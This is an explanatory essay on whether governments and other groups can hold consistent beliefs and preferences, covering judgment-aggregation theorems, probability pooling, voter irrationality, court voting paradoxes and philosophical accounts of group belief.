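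A simple way to score beliefs held without probabilities is +1 for a true belief, −2 for a false one and 0 for having no opinion. Someone who believes two claims that cannot both be true scores −1 at best, which is worse than having no opinion on either. This does not always hold for larger sets of beliefs. Suppose a transport ministry has 100 independent projects, each with a 95% chance of finishing on budget, and believes of each one that it will. The ministry also keeps a reserve fund because it believes that at least one project will overrun. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true. But the chance that all 100 projects finish on budget is only about 0.6%, so the belief that at least one will overrun is also very probably true, and dropping any of the 101 beliefs would lower the ministry's expected score.

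The ministry's probabilities are coherent, so no bookmaker could use them to guarantee the ministry a loss. Any organisation with thousands of slightly uncertain beliefs should expect some of them to be false. Showing that a government's beliefs cannot all be true therefore does not yet reveal a fault. Two beliefs that directly contradict each other are much better evidence of a fault.

### The same money, fewer lives

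Inconsistent spending can waste lives even if nobody exploits it. Suppose an air-safety agency pays $12 million for each life it saves, while a health agency has unfunded projects that would save lives for $3 million each. Moving $120 million from air safety to health would lose 10 lives and save 40, so 30 more people would live for the same total spending. Both agencies may be right about every fact, so the waste doesn't depend on a false belief.

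Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the general argument with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no single price per life fits his choices, he could save more lives by reallocating the same money. He need not have a price in mind, because the price is only a pattern in what he funds. Large projects complicate the argument, because someone with $100 million cannot fund a $200 million project, even if it would save 100,000 lives. The two agencies' figures must also be the cost of saving one more life, not the average cost per life. An agency's average could be $12 million even if cutting its budget would lose a life for every $2 million cut.

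A government might reply that it values some lives more than others. If the 10 air passengers are children, the 40 patients are pensioners and the government counts one child as five pensioners, the transfer loses more than it gains. But the government then has to use that rate in every programme. Suppose one programme lets five pensioners die to save one child, and another lets one child die to save two pensioners. Together they leave the number of children saved unchanged and let three more pensioners die, which is worse however the government weighs children against pensioners. Real programmes do differ in how much they spend per life saved.

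Arbital's entry concludes that anyone who avoids this kind of waste must behave as if they were maximising expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that any theorem shows this, but the $120 million calculation is correct whether or not one does.

Separate budgets are a poor defence here, although they were a good one against the bookmaker. They explain why nobody moves the money, and each agency may be doing its job well, but the 30 deaths are still avoidable. To call this inefficient, a critic only has to show that the government wants to save lives in general, not just the lives of air passengers.

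### Sensible choices and false beliefs

The town council's false speed figure did no harm where nobody acted on it, and a false belief can be harmless even when somebody does act on it. Suppose a wall would prevent a flood that would do $100 million of damage. The housing ministry puts the chance of the flood at 0.1, so it expects $10 million of damage, but the true chance is 0.3, which makes the expected damage $30 million. If the wall costs $40 million, the ministry will refuse to build it, and that is the right decision on either estimate. If the wall costs $15 million, the ministry will refuse again, but it should have built the wall because the expected damage is really $30 million.

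Refusing the $15 million wall was sensible given what the ministry believed, but it may still have been inefficient, because instrumental efficiency depends on the agent's goals and the observer's probabilities. If it depended on the agent's own probabilities instead, anyone who acted sensibly on a delusion would count as efficient, including a man who spends all his savings tonight because he expects the world to end tomorrow. Using the agent's own probabilities might also give no answer for a government whose ministries disagree, because the wall is worth building at the environment ministry's probability of 0.3 but not at the housing ministry's 0.1.

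The observer has to treat the refusal as evidence about the probability of a flood, as with a chess engine's odd move. The wall breaks even at an annual flood probability of 0.15. An observer who began at 0.3 and moved to 0.2 after learning of the refusal should still call the refusal inefficient, but not if the estimate fell to 0.12. The observer could also be wrong, and one flood would not show who was right, because an event with an annual probability of 0.1 happens about one year in ten.

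### Who gains from a strange belief

Caplan argues that a false belief can do the person who holds it more good than harm, whereas people who mock the odd beliefs of states usually assume that such beliefs are a handicap. People indulge in pleasant beliefs when being wrong does them little harm. A surgeon might like to believe that drinking does no harm to surgery, but lawsuits would make this belief expensive, while the same surgeon can believe anything about tariffs because one vote almost never decides an election.

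Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, gives a numerical example. A protectionist policy makes every voter $1,000 worse off, but each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that protection helps. If p is the probability that one vote decides the outcome, the belief is worth having as long as

10 − 1,000p > 0

That means p must be below 1%, and in a national election it is far lower. So everyone votes for protection and ends up $990 worse off. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. Each voter sincerely holds the belief and gains by holding it, but loses more because the others hold it too.

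Ignorance alone would do less damage than errors that lean the same way. If 90% of voters knew nothing and flipped coins, they would split about evenly and the informed 10% would decide the election. In a 1996 survey, 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans answered the same 37 questions, and the two groups differed significantly on 34 of them. The public was much gloomier about foreign trade, for example, and much more worried about job losses from technology. Caplan found that neither income nor political ideology explained the gap. If the economists are right, this suggests that the public's errors do lean one way.

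*The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* objects that these errors are plain ignorance that nobody chose, and that Caplan has no evidence for blaming emotion or ideology. On Caplan's account, people leave a pleasant belief unexamined until it harms them, so nobody has to see the truth and then reject it. His students are a weak example. They get angry when they hear that high wages cause unemployment, yet they don't ask for a million dollars a year when they apply for jobs, but a student can know better than to ask for that without any theory of the labour market. Stalin is a better example, because he set aside his ideology when it threatened the Soviet atomic bomb project. But Caplan admits that Stalin may have privately scoffed at the ideology all along and only professed it.

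Politicians have more influence over policy than voters do, but their incentives are not much better. According to *The Ultra-Selective Rationality of Politicians*, politicians will lose votes at the next election if they misjudge what voters want, but may lose none if they misjudge what a policy will do. Those who sincerely share the voters' mistakes may even have an advantage over cynics who only pretend to. A false belief can therefore help a politician win elections while making the country poorer.

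Caplan's theory doesn't explain why people in different countries find different beliefs comforting. In a 2005 survey, 72% of Americans but only 36% of the French agreed that free enterprise was the best system on which to base the future. Bénabou (2008), in *Ideology*, offers a model in which two countries with the same evidence can settle on different beliefs. It works as follows:

1. Citizens receive news about whether a public programme, such as state education, works well.
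2. If the news is bad, each of them either accepts it or puts it out of mind.
3. They vote on taxes to pay for the programme and decide how much of their own money to invest privately.
4. They wait years for the results, and in the meantime they care about how hopeful they feel.

If everyone else is in denial, the majority will vote for the failing programme anyway. A realist makes better private investments but has to pay the same taxes and live with the knowledge that they are wasted. This makes denial more attractive, an effect Bénabou calls Mutually Assured Delusion. If everyone else is realistic, they vote the programme down, and the vote reveals the bad news, so denial is pointless. The model works equally well for blind faith in markets. In the model, worse performance by the state can strengthen people's faith in it, because the truth becomes more painful.

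Bénabou's citizens really hold their beliefs. If they care enough about hope, denial can leave all of them better off once bad news has arrived, but it leaves them worse off when averaged over good and bad news. Suppose the programme has a 50% chance of working. Realists are fully confident after good news and have no hope after bad news. People who always suppress bad news remember good news either way, so if they allow for this habit, their confidence is 50% in both cases. Average hope is the same in both societies. Denial only moves some of it from good times to bad, and it also leads to wasted taxes and poor private investments. Bénabou suggests that this is why societies protect free speech in advance, even though they may want to silence whoever brings bad news when it comes. If people are naive about their denial, however, they keep more of their hope, and denial could leave them better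 off on average.

People sometimes misrepresent their own views in public for fear of punishment or disapproval, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Suppose ten officials privately doubt their minister's growth forecast. Two of them will say so once one other person has, a third will speak after two others, a fourth after three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody speaks first, so the forecast appears to have unanimous support. If one of the first two then speaks anyway, the other follows, then the third, until all ten have rejected the forecast. The official position collapses without anyone changing their private opinion.

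Until then, each official gains by staying out of trouble and the minister by keeping the forecast, but the government loses the advice it pays ten people to give. A secret ballot is a reasonable way to tell this situation from Bénabou's. The ten officials would reject the forecast, but citizens who had put the bad news out of their minds would go on supporting the programme.

Governments can also benefit from leaving their position unclear. For decades the United States has mostly declined to say whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Suppose China would invade if it put the chance of American intervention below 40%, and Taiwan would declare independence, and so provoke a war, if it put the chance above 80%. A clear answer either way would lead to war, but ambiguity would preserve the peace if it kept both estimates between 40% and 80%. That would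 benefit the people who would otherwise be fighting, and the United States if it wants peace. The danger is that one side will misread the signals.

Strategic ambiguity need not involve any false belief, but it can still produce contradictory statements. American leaders may know exactly what they would do if Taiwan were attacked, or they may not have decided. In May 2022 President Biden answered yes when asked whether the United States would defend Taiwan militarily, and the White House then said that its policy had not changed. Anyone can call a contradiction deliberate afterwards, so it is better to look at what the government has prepared to do. If its military plans, weapons purchases and agreements with allies fit together, only the official position is ambiguous. If the navy's plans depend on bases that the diplomats have promised not to use, the government is confused.

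## How consistent members can produce an inconsistent body

A government can contradict itself even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose a cabinet of three ministers votes on three claims about a rival state: that it has a certain weapon, that it would use such a weapon if it had one, and that both claims are true.

| | Has the weapon | Would use it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
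| Second minister | Yes | No | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister's answers are consistent, but the cabinet's are not. The cabinet accepts that the rival has the weapon and that the rival would use it, yet it denies that both are true. This happens because a different majority accepts each claim. The first and second ministers believe the rival has the weapon, the first and third believe the rival would use it, and only the first believes both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, a name Philip Pettit coined in 2001.

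### A paradox from the courts

Lawyers noticed the problem before philosophers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the mathematician Poisson pointed out something similar in 1837, as did the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. The modern discussion began in 1986 with the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who called the problem the doctrinal paradox.

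Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give the example of three judges hearing a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The defendant loses if the court votes on each point and works out the verdict from the results, but wins by two votes to one if the judges vote directly on the verdict.

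Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* analyses a real example, the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel. A 1992 law made Eastern Enterprises pay for lifetime health benefits for miners it had employed before it left the coal business in 1965. The company argued that the law violated both the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Due Process Clause, which, as the court reads it, forbids arbitrary and irrational laws. Either violation alone would have made the law unconstitutional.

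| | Violates the Takings Clause? | Violates the Due Process Clause? | Unconstitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and three others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breyer and three others | No | No | No |
| Court | No, 5–4 | No, 8–1 | Yes, 5–4 |

A majority rejected each reason for finding the law unconstitutional, and a majority found it unconstitutional anyway. No justice held that combination of views. (O'Connor's group formally left the due process question open, but their opinion made it clear that they thought the claim hopeless.)

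### Why no voting rule is safe

The obvious remedy is a better voting rule, but List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can have three attractive properties and always avoid the problem. They consider a group that votes on at least two separate claims, P and Q, and also on "P and Q" and its denial. They assume that every member's set of judgments is

- complete, so that for each claim it contains either the claim or its denial;
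- consistent, so that it never contains both;
- deductively closed, so that it contains every claim on the list that follows from the others it contains.

The group's judgments should meet the same standards, and the rule that produces them should satisfy three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule must work for every combination of opinions that such members could hold.
- **Anonymity.** It must not matter who holds which opinions. If two ministers swap all their opinions, the result stays the same.
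- **Systematicity.** The group's verdict on a claim must depend only on the members' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim. If exactly the same people support two claims, the group must accept both or reject both.

The proof begins with anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters counts, and that a given number counts equally for every claim. In the cabinet, two ministers believe that the rival has the weapon, two believe that it would use it, and two deny that both are true, so the rule must accept all three judgments or reject all three. If it accepts them, the cabinet contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the cabinet has rejected the denial that both claims are true, so completeness requires it to accept that they are. This implies that the rival has the weapon, which the cabinet has also rejected.

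The proof extends to any larger odd number of ministers if we add them in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who rejects both. Each pair gives all three judgments one more supporter, so the argument still works. The even case is simpler, because if half the members accept "both" and half deny it, the rule must accept the claim and its denial together or reject them together.

The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so requiring two-thirds support doesn't help. Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, since it seems odd to hold a separate vote on "both" when the votes on the two parts already settle the answer. List and Pettit call the condition demanding. But Franz Dietrich and Christian List later proved a theorem with a weaker condition, which lets the rule treat claims differently as long as the verdict on each claim depends only on the votes on that claim. If the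 group must also accept whatever all its members accept, only dictatorships remain, in which one member's judgments always become the group's.

### Rankings that go round in circles

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered a similar problem for preferences in 1785. An earlier example was a ministry that ranked rail above road, road above buses, and buses above rail. Three ministers with perfectly sensible rankings can produce that result by majority vote:

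| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Rail | Road | Buses |
| Second minister | Road | Buses | Rail |
| Third minister | Buses | Rail | Road |

Rail beats road, road beats buses, and buses beat rail, each by two votes to one. If the cabinet first votes between two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever decides the order of voting can choose the policy.

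In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles while meeting three conditions. The group must prefer one option to another if every member does, its ranking of any two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and no member may be a dictator. Arrow's theorem is connected to List and Pettit's because a ranking is itself a set of connected judgments, such as "rail is better than road". Dietrich and List derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from a theorem of their own.

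Many group decisions do not need consistent reasons. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Jane thinks its food is worse but wants the bistro because it is nearby. Lisa prefers the other restaurant's food. A majority thinks quality should decide and a majority thinks the other restaurant has better food, but the friends can still go to the bistro because two of them want to. Kornhauser and Sager argue that many votes by legislatures on which projects to fund are of this kind. If councillors vote for a bypass for incompatible reasons, the council doesn't contradict itself by building it. The dilemma matters when a body commits itself to its reasons as well as its decision, as a court does when it issues an opinion, or when officials elsewhere will act on its answers.

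### Averaging probabilities

Yes-or-no votes don't show how confident the ministers are, so a possible way out of the dilemma is to combine their probabilities instead. An average of coherent probabilities is always coherent at any one moment, but problems arise when the ministers receive new information.

Suppose that two advisers consider whether a rival will test a missile this year (A) and whether its harvest will fail (B). One gives each event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. Both advisers treat the events as independent, so news about the harvest would not change either's estimate for the missile. The government can combine their opinions in two ways:

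1. **It averages and then learns that the harvest has failed.** The first adviser gives the two events together a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second gives them 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.41. The average probability of a failed harvest is 0.5, so the probability of a test rises to 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82.
2. **The advisers learn that the harvest has failed and then it averages.** They still say 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.5.

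Neither adviser thinks the harvest is evidence about the missile, but in the averaged opinion it is strong evidence. This is partly reasonable, because the failed harvest suggests that the first adviser understands the rival better. If the government responded by giving the first adviser a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, it would reach 0.82 by the second method too. The mistake is to plan from the averaged opinion and then average again with equal weights.

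A bookmaker can exploit that mistake. Before the harvest, the bookmaker sells the government a ticket for $0.82 that pays $1 if there is a missile test, with a refund if the harvest doesn't fail. The bookmaker also buys a ticket from the government for $0.16 that pays $0.32 if the harvest doesn't fail. If the harvest fails, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket at the government's new price of $0.50 and gains $0.82 − $0.50 − $0.16 = $0.16. If it doesn't fail, the bookmaker refunds the first ticket, collects $0.32 on the second, and again gains $0.16. The government can't defend itself by saying that its members are separate believers, as the two ministries that disagreed about the flood could, because it has adopted the average as its own opinion.

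*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) recommends geometric pooling as a repair. Geometric pooling combines the advisers' probabilities for each complete description of what might happen. With two equally trusted advisers, it multiplies their two probabilities for each description, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| | First adviser | Second adviser | Square root of product | Pooled |
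|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and failed harvest | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Test only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Failed harvest only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The pooled probability of a test is 0.5 both before and after the harvest, whether the pooling happens before or after the news arrives. News of a failed harvest only removes the second and fourth rows and scales up the others, so each adviser's ratio between the remaining rows stays the same, and the pooled ratio depends only on those ratios.

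Geometric pooling has drawbacks too. If one adviser gives something zero probability, the government must do the same, however confident everyone else is. The method can also override agreement. Suppose one ministry puts the chance of a river flood at 0.4 and a sea flood at 0.1, another puts them at 0.1 and 0.4, and both rule out the two happening together. They agree that the chance of a flood is 0.5. The geometric means are 0.2 for a river flood, 0.2 for a sea flood and 0.5 for no flood. Rescaling these to sum to 1 puts the chance of a flood at about 0.44.

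Both kinds of averaging can also waste information. Suppose that a surprise attack has a 1% chance in any month, and that two agencies each detect a different, independent warning sign that is 20 times as likely when an attack is coming. Each agency will raise its estimate to about 17%, and any average of the two will also be about 17%. But someone who knew about both signs would put the chance at about 80%. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that people miss how strong two weak signals of a rare event are together, and that common ways of combining opinions can give results very different from the correct one. A government can therefore have coherent probabilities and still fail to use what its agencies know.

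### Beliefs and values together

Governments have to combine their members' goals as well as their beliefs, which causes a further problem. Dietrich mentions citizens who all want their state to leave a union, but for opposite reasons. Some think leaving will open the country to the world, others think it will isolate the country, and each group wants the outcome it expects. The table shows two ministers in this position, who both value staying in the union at 0.

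| | Value if leaving opens the country | Value if leaving isolates it | Chance that it opens | Expected value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | +1 | −2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Second minister | −2 | +1 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both ministers want to leave, but a government that averages their beliefs and their values will stay. It would stay however it combined their beliefs, because the average value they give to leaving is −0.5 in every outcome. The government therefore violates the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer whatever all its members prefer.

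*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proved that this kind of conflict is general. It assumed that a group bases its beliefs only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, adopts any belief they all share, and always respects the Pareto principle in its choices. A group can meet all these conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs and ignoring everyone else's.

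Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached similar conclusions from the members' preferences between uncertain options. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a weak Pareto principle leads to dictatorship. A stronger version, which also requires the group to side with members who have a preference when the others are indifferent, cannot be satisfied unless the members have the same beliefs or the same values. Mongin later observed that some theorists responded by giving up the Pareto principle and others by giving up the requirement that the group maximise expected utility.

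Giving up some of the Pareto principle seems reasonable here. The ministers agree about leaving only because they disagree about what will happen, and at least one is likely to be disappointed. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the principle only where the members agree about the probabilities on which the choice depends. The group can then average both beliefs and values, but the missile bookmaker can still exploit it. Dietrich weakens the principle further and shows that, if the group must also respond consistently to news, it has to average values and pool beliefs geometrically. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that even agreement about probabilities can mislead, since members may agree only because each lacks information that another has.

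### Ways out and what they give up

Real bodies avoid contradictions by giving up one of List and Pettit's conditions or by leaving some questions open. The three ministers who disagreed about the weapon can end up with very different official positions, depending on the procedure:

| Procedure | Has the weapon | Would use it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two parts and infer the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
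| Vote on "both", then on the weapon, and infer the rest | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on "both", then on its use, and infer the rest | No | Yes | No |
| Accept only unanimous judgments | No position | No position | No position |

The first three rows exactly match the opinions of the first, second and third ministers, so whoever chooses among these procedures chooses which minister's opinions become official.

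Voting on the premises ensures that the government's reasons support its conclusion, but every member may reject that conclusion. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one, and the group decides on a sacrifice that all three oppose. Premise voting also rewards dishonesty. The second minister, who thinks the rival would never use its weapon, can stop the cabinet from accepting "both" by pretending to doubt that the weapon exists.

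Members may not agree on what the premises are, either. In 2007 the Supreme Court considered whether taxpayers could sue over certain spending by the executive branch. Seven justices thought an old precedent was still good law and six thought it allowed the suit, but the taxpayers lost 5–4 because two of those six thought the court should overrule the precedent. The case had seemed to raise only one issue. Cohen found 11 cases of this type in the court's history and argues that voting issue by issue would not prevent them, because almost any issue can split into a question about the precedent and a question about whether to keep it.

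Judges rarely defer to the majority's view of the premises. Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, looked at more than 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have voted against their own conclusion because most colleagues disagreed with a step in the reasoning behind it. Only two justices had done so, both in one 1971 case, until two more did so in later cases that Rogers criticises. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest that judges facing a paradox should hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use. But judges who care mostly about the verdict can vote for whichever procedure produces the one they want.

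Answering questions in a fixed order guarantees consistency if earlier answers bind later ones, but the order can then decide the answer, as the second and third rows of the table show. In a government, the order often depends on which question happened to come up first. If the cabinet ruled out a nuclear attack by a rival in the spring, and decided in the summer that the rival had the weapon, it must conclude in the autumn that the rival would never use it, although two of the three ministers think that it would.

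Governments also delegate questions to experts. Suppose the second minister runs the intelligence service and decides whether the weapon exists, while the third runs the foreign ministry and decides whether the rival would use it. Both say yes, so the government concludes that the rival has the weapon and would use it, a conclusion neither minister believes. Delegation uses specialised knowledge well but treats members unequally. It guarantees consistency only if the experts' questions are logically independent and there is no separate vote on the conclusion.

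Letting a single head decide is the simplest solution, since the government's judgments will be as consistent as the head's. But it wastes what everyone else knows. If three ministers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 78% of the time, while a head no wiser than the others will be right only 70% of the time. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which the head decides only when the members' votes conflict, and the members can appeal the decision.

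Alternatively, a body can require a large majority for each judgment and accept that it will often have no position. With three connected claims, requiring more than two-thirds of members ensures consistency. Fewer than a third of the members then dissent from any one accepted judgment, so at least one member agrees with all of them. Because that member is consistent, the body's judgments are too. With ten claims, the threshold rises to 90%. List and Pettit warn that a group that can act only when it largely agrees will seldom act.

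A group with an odd number of members needs no special procedure if they can stand in a row so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The person in the middle is then in every majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as that person's. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) is an example. A judge had struck down both a federal agency's policy on research grants and its cancellation of particular grants, and the government asked the court to suspend both parts of the ruling. Four justices would have suspended neither part, and four would have suspended both. Justice Barrett, in the middle, would have suspended only the part about the cancelled grants, and the court did the same.

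The result was consistent, but eight of the nine justices had wanted to treat the two requests alike. If the court had also voted on whether the requests should get the same answer, it would presumably have said yes and contradicted itself. Whether a group's opinions are consistent depends on which questions its members vote on.

### How often governments run into the problem

The theorems prove that every suitable rule fails for some combination of opinions, but the members of a real government may not hold such a combination. Suppose that each of three ministers is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views about the weapon and its use, independently of the others. The dilemma then arises in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. Under the same assumptions, the figure approaches 25% in a large assembly. Ministers who belong to one party and have discussed the matter will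 probably disagree in more orderly ways, which should make the dilemma rarer.

The Supreme Court's record also suggests that this kind of inconsistency is rare. Scholars had found roughly 20 voting paradoxes in the court's history before Cohen described the 11 that involve precedent. But the court is unusual because its members publish their reasons. A cabinet normally announces only its decision, so outsiders cannot count the cases in which a majority accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion.

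Contradictions are harder to spot when the votes are months apart. List and Pettit imagine a party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. If it won't borrow, its first two decisions commit it to cutting other spending, but a majority may oppose that. Each member can still be consistent, because some voted against the tax cut and others against the defence spending. The party can notice the conflict and reverse an earlier decision, though this means overruling a majority on something. List and Pettit's later theory of group agents makes this kind of self-correction central.

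An inconsistent official record is therefore weak evidence that the officials who produced it are foolish or dishonest. Officials may also disagree behind a consistent record, because a chairman or a well-chosen agenda may have removed the conflict. Many contradictions in government can be explained without a theorem, because the ministries concerned never voted together, and political scientists often treat even a single legislature as a collection of actors.

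A further question is whether a contradiction affects what the government does. Suppose the cabinet publishes all three of its votes about the rival's weapon. The defence ministry cites the votes affirming that the rival has the weapon and would use it, and asks for money to build shelters. The finance ministry cites the vote denying that both are true, and refuses. The government will either build the shelters or not, so its operative assumption may be consistent even though its official position is not.

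## Whether a state can have beliefs of its own

Whether anybody believes all three of the cabinet's contradictory judgments about its rival's weapon depends on what it takes for a group to believe something. Philosophers disagree about this, and their theories differ most clearly when a group's official position conflicts with what its members think.

### Three test cases

A jury must decide whether Smith was driving a car that hit a cyclist. A witness blurts out that a neighbour saw Smith at the wheel, and the judge tells the jurors to disregard this as hearsay. All twelve jurors privately believe that Smith was driving. But they follow the judge's instruction, and because the rest of the evidence suggests that Smith's brother was driving, they find that Smith was not the driver.

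A paint company's scientists discover that its paint damages the lungs. The ten directors read the scientists' report and believe it. They set money aside for lawsuits and announce that the paint is safe. Most of the company's 5,000 employees have never heard of the report and believe the announcement.

A transport ministry's official position is that a new railway will open in 2030. Every official privately expects it to open in 2033, but none of them says so at work. The ministry has arranged to give up its old trains in 2030.

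### Adding up the members' beliefs

The simplest view is that a group believes something when all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls such views summative and gives the philosopher Anthony Quinton as an example. He thought talk of a group's beliefs was "plainly metaphorical" and always an indirect way of talking about its members. This view is attractive because a group contains no mind besides its members' minds. Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, adds that it would be strange to call a group angry if none of its members were angry, and asks why belief should be different.

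On the summative view, a group believes what most of its members believe. A jury believes that Smith was driving if most of the jurors do, and a ministry believes that a railway will open in 2033 if most of its officials do. Now suppose a company announces that its paint is safe. Most of its employees believe this, but everyone who approved the announcement knew it was false. The summative view implies that the announcement was sincere, which is hard to accept. Counting only the directors' beliefs would avoid this result, but then the theory has to explain whose beliefs count.

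The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued against the summative view in *Modelling collective belief*. Shokri illustrates the objections with ten friends who each privately think that Banff is the best place to camp. If they haven't discussed it and someone asks one of them where the group wants to go, the honest answer is that the group hasn't decided. So a group doesn't necessarily believe something just because all its members do. The same experts might also sit on two juries, one for modern art and one for classical art, and award a painting a prize in only one of the competitions. A defender can reply that the experts believe both that the painting is good modern art and that it is poor classical art. Compromises are harder for a defender to explain. If Banff were instead nobody's favourite, the friends might still settle on it because each person's favourite is unacceptable to someone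 else.

### Commitments and procedures

Gilbert holds that people collectively believe something if and only if they are "jointly committed to believe" it "as a body", a definition that Townsend quotes in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*. The members become committed once each has openly shown that they are ready to let the belief stand as the group's, and everyone knows that everyone is ready. They then have to answer to one another. This explains, as the summative view can't, why a railway official who tells a reporter that the line will open in 2033 can expect a rebuke even from colleagues who privately agree.

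If the jurors and officials have made such commitments, the jury believes that Smith was not driving and the ministry believes in 2030. Critics object that these are not beliefs. Shokri describes a chess game in which a player promotes a pawn but has no spare white queen, so both players agree to treat a captured black queen as white for the rest of the game. Neither believes that it is white. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela, whose theory is similar to the commitment account, discusses a communist party that officially holds that capitalist countries will soon perish, although no member believes it. He calls this a "spurious group belief". Shokri replies that the phrase is contradictory, because nobody can take a claim as true while thinking it false.

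In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, Gilbert answers that collective beliefs can aim at truth, as other beliefs do, and that the term "collective acceptance" better fits something else. The test cases suggest that both sides are partly right. The jury would have changed its finding if the judge had admitted a video of Smith at the wheel, so the finding responds to evidence, though only to some of it. But if the ministry would keep its 2030 date however late the tracks were, because the minister had promised it, the date is more like the black queen.

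List and Pettit, who proved the impossibility theorem about voting rules, defend group agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011). *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that, in their view, an agent needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. On this functionalist view, something is a belief because of the role it plays, and a set of minutes and budgets could play that role as well as a brain. Governments, companies and churches can therefore all qualify as agents.

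The best argument from those who think a group can have beliefs of its own is that a group that corrects its own contradictions will sometimes have to adopt a judgment that most of its members reject. To predict what the group will do next, we then have to consult the group's judgments on the matter, because a survey of its members would give the wrong answer.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen argues that treating groups as agents doesn't help explain or predict what they do. Members often have a reason to misreport their opinions on one question to win on another, as when a minister pretends to doubt that a rival has a weapon. The group may then adopt a false belief that its evidence doesn't support. This is a good objection to predicting a cabinet's judgments from its evidence alone, because the ministers' incentives matter too. But once the cabinet has adopted the false belief, knowing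 about it can still help an observer predict what the cabinet will do.

### Belief as whatever predicts conduct

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties belief to successful prediction. Suppose an observer wants to predict what a state will do after foreign troops gather on its border. The observer can use what Dennett calls the intentional stance:

1. Treat the state as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation. It has satellites over the border, so it should know about the troops.
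3. Work out what it ought to want, such as to survive.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes, perhaps by calling up its reserves.

For Dennett, anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this method reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. The method works on people nearly all the time. It also works on chess computers and even on clams, which it predicts will not relax their grip until they are convinced that the danger has passed.

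Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, which means predicting that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. A lot of government behaviour is predictable in the same way. Anyone who has read the tax office's rules can predict that it will send out reminders in January, without supposing that it wants anything. Better evidence that a government has beliefs comes from cases its rules don't cover, where it finds a new way to get the same result.

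Deborah Tollefsen applies Dennett's approach, known as interpretivism, to organisations. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she argues that certain groups are literally agents with beliefs and intentions. This standard for agency may be too low, since treating something as an agent can be useful even when it is plainly not one. Dennett mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by supposing that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground. In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen requires an agent to have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and for which it has authority and responsibility. A government plausibly meets this requirement, unlike lightning, because a parliament can ask a minister to reconcile a new policy with the government's other commitments, and the minister has to answer for colleagues as well.

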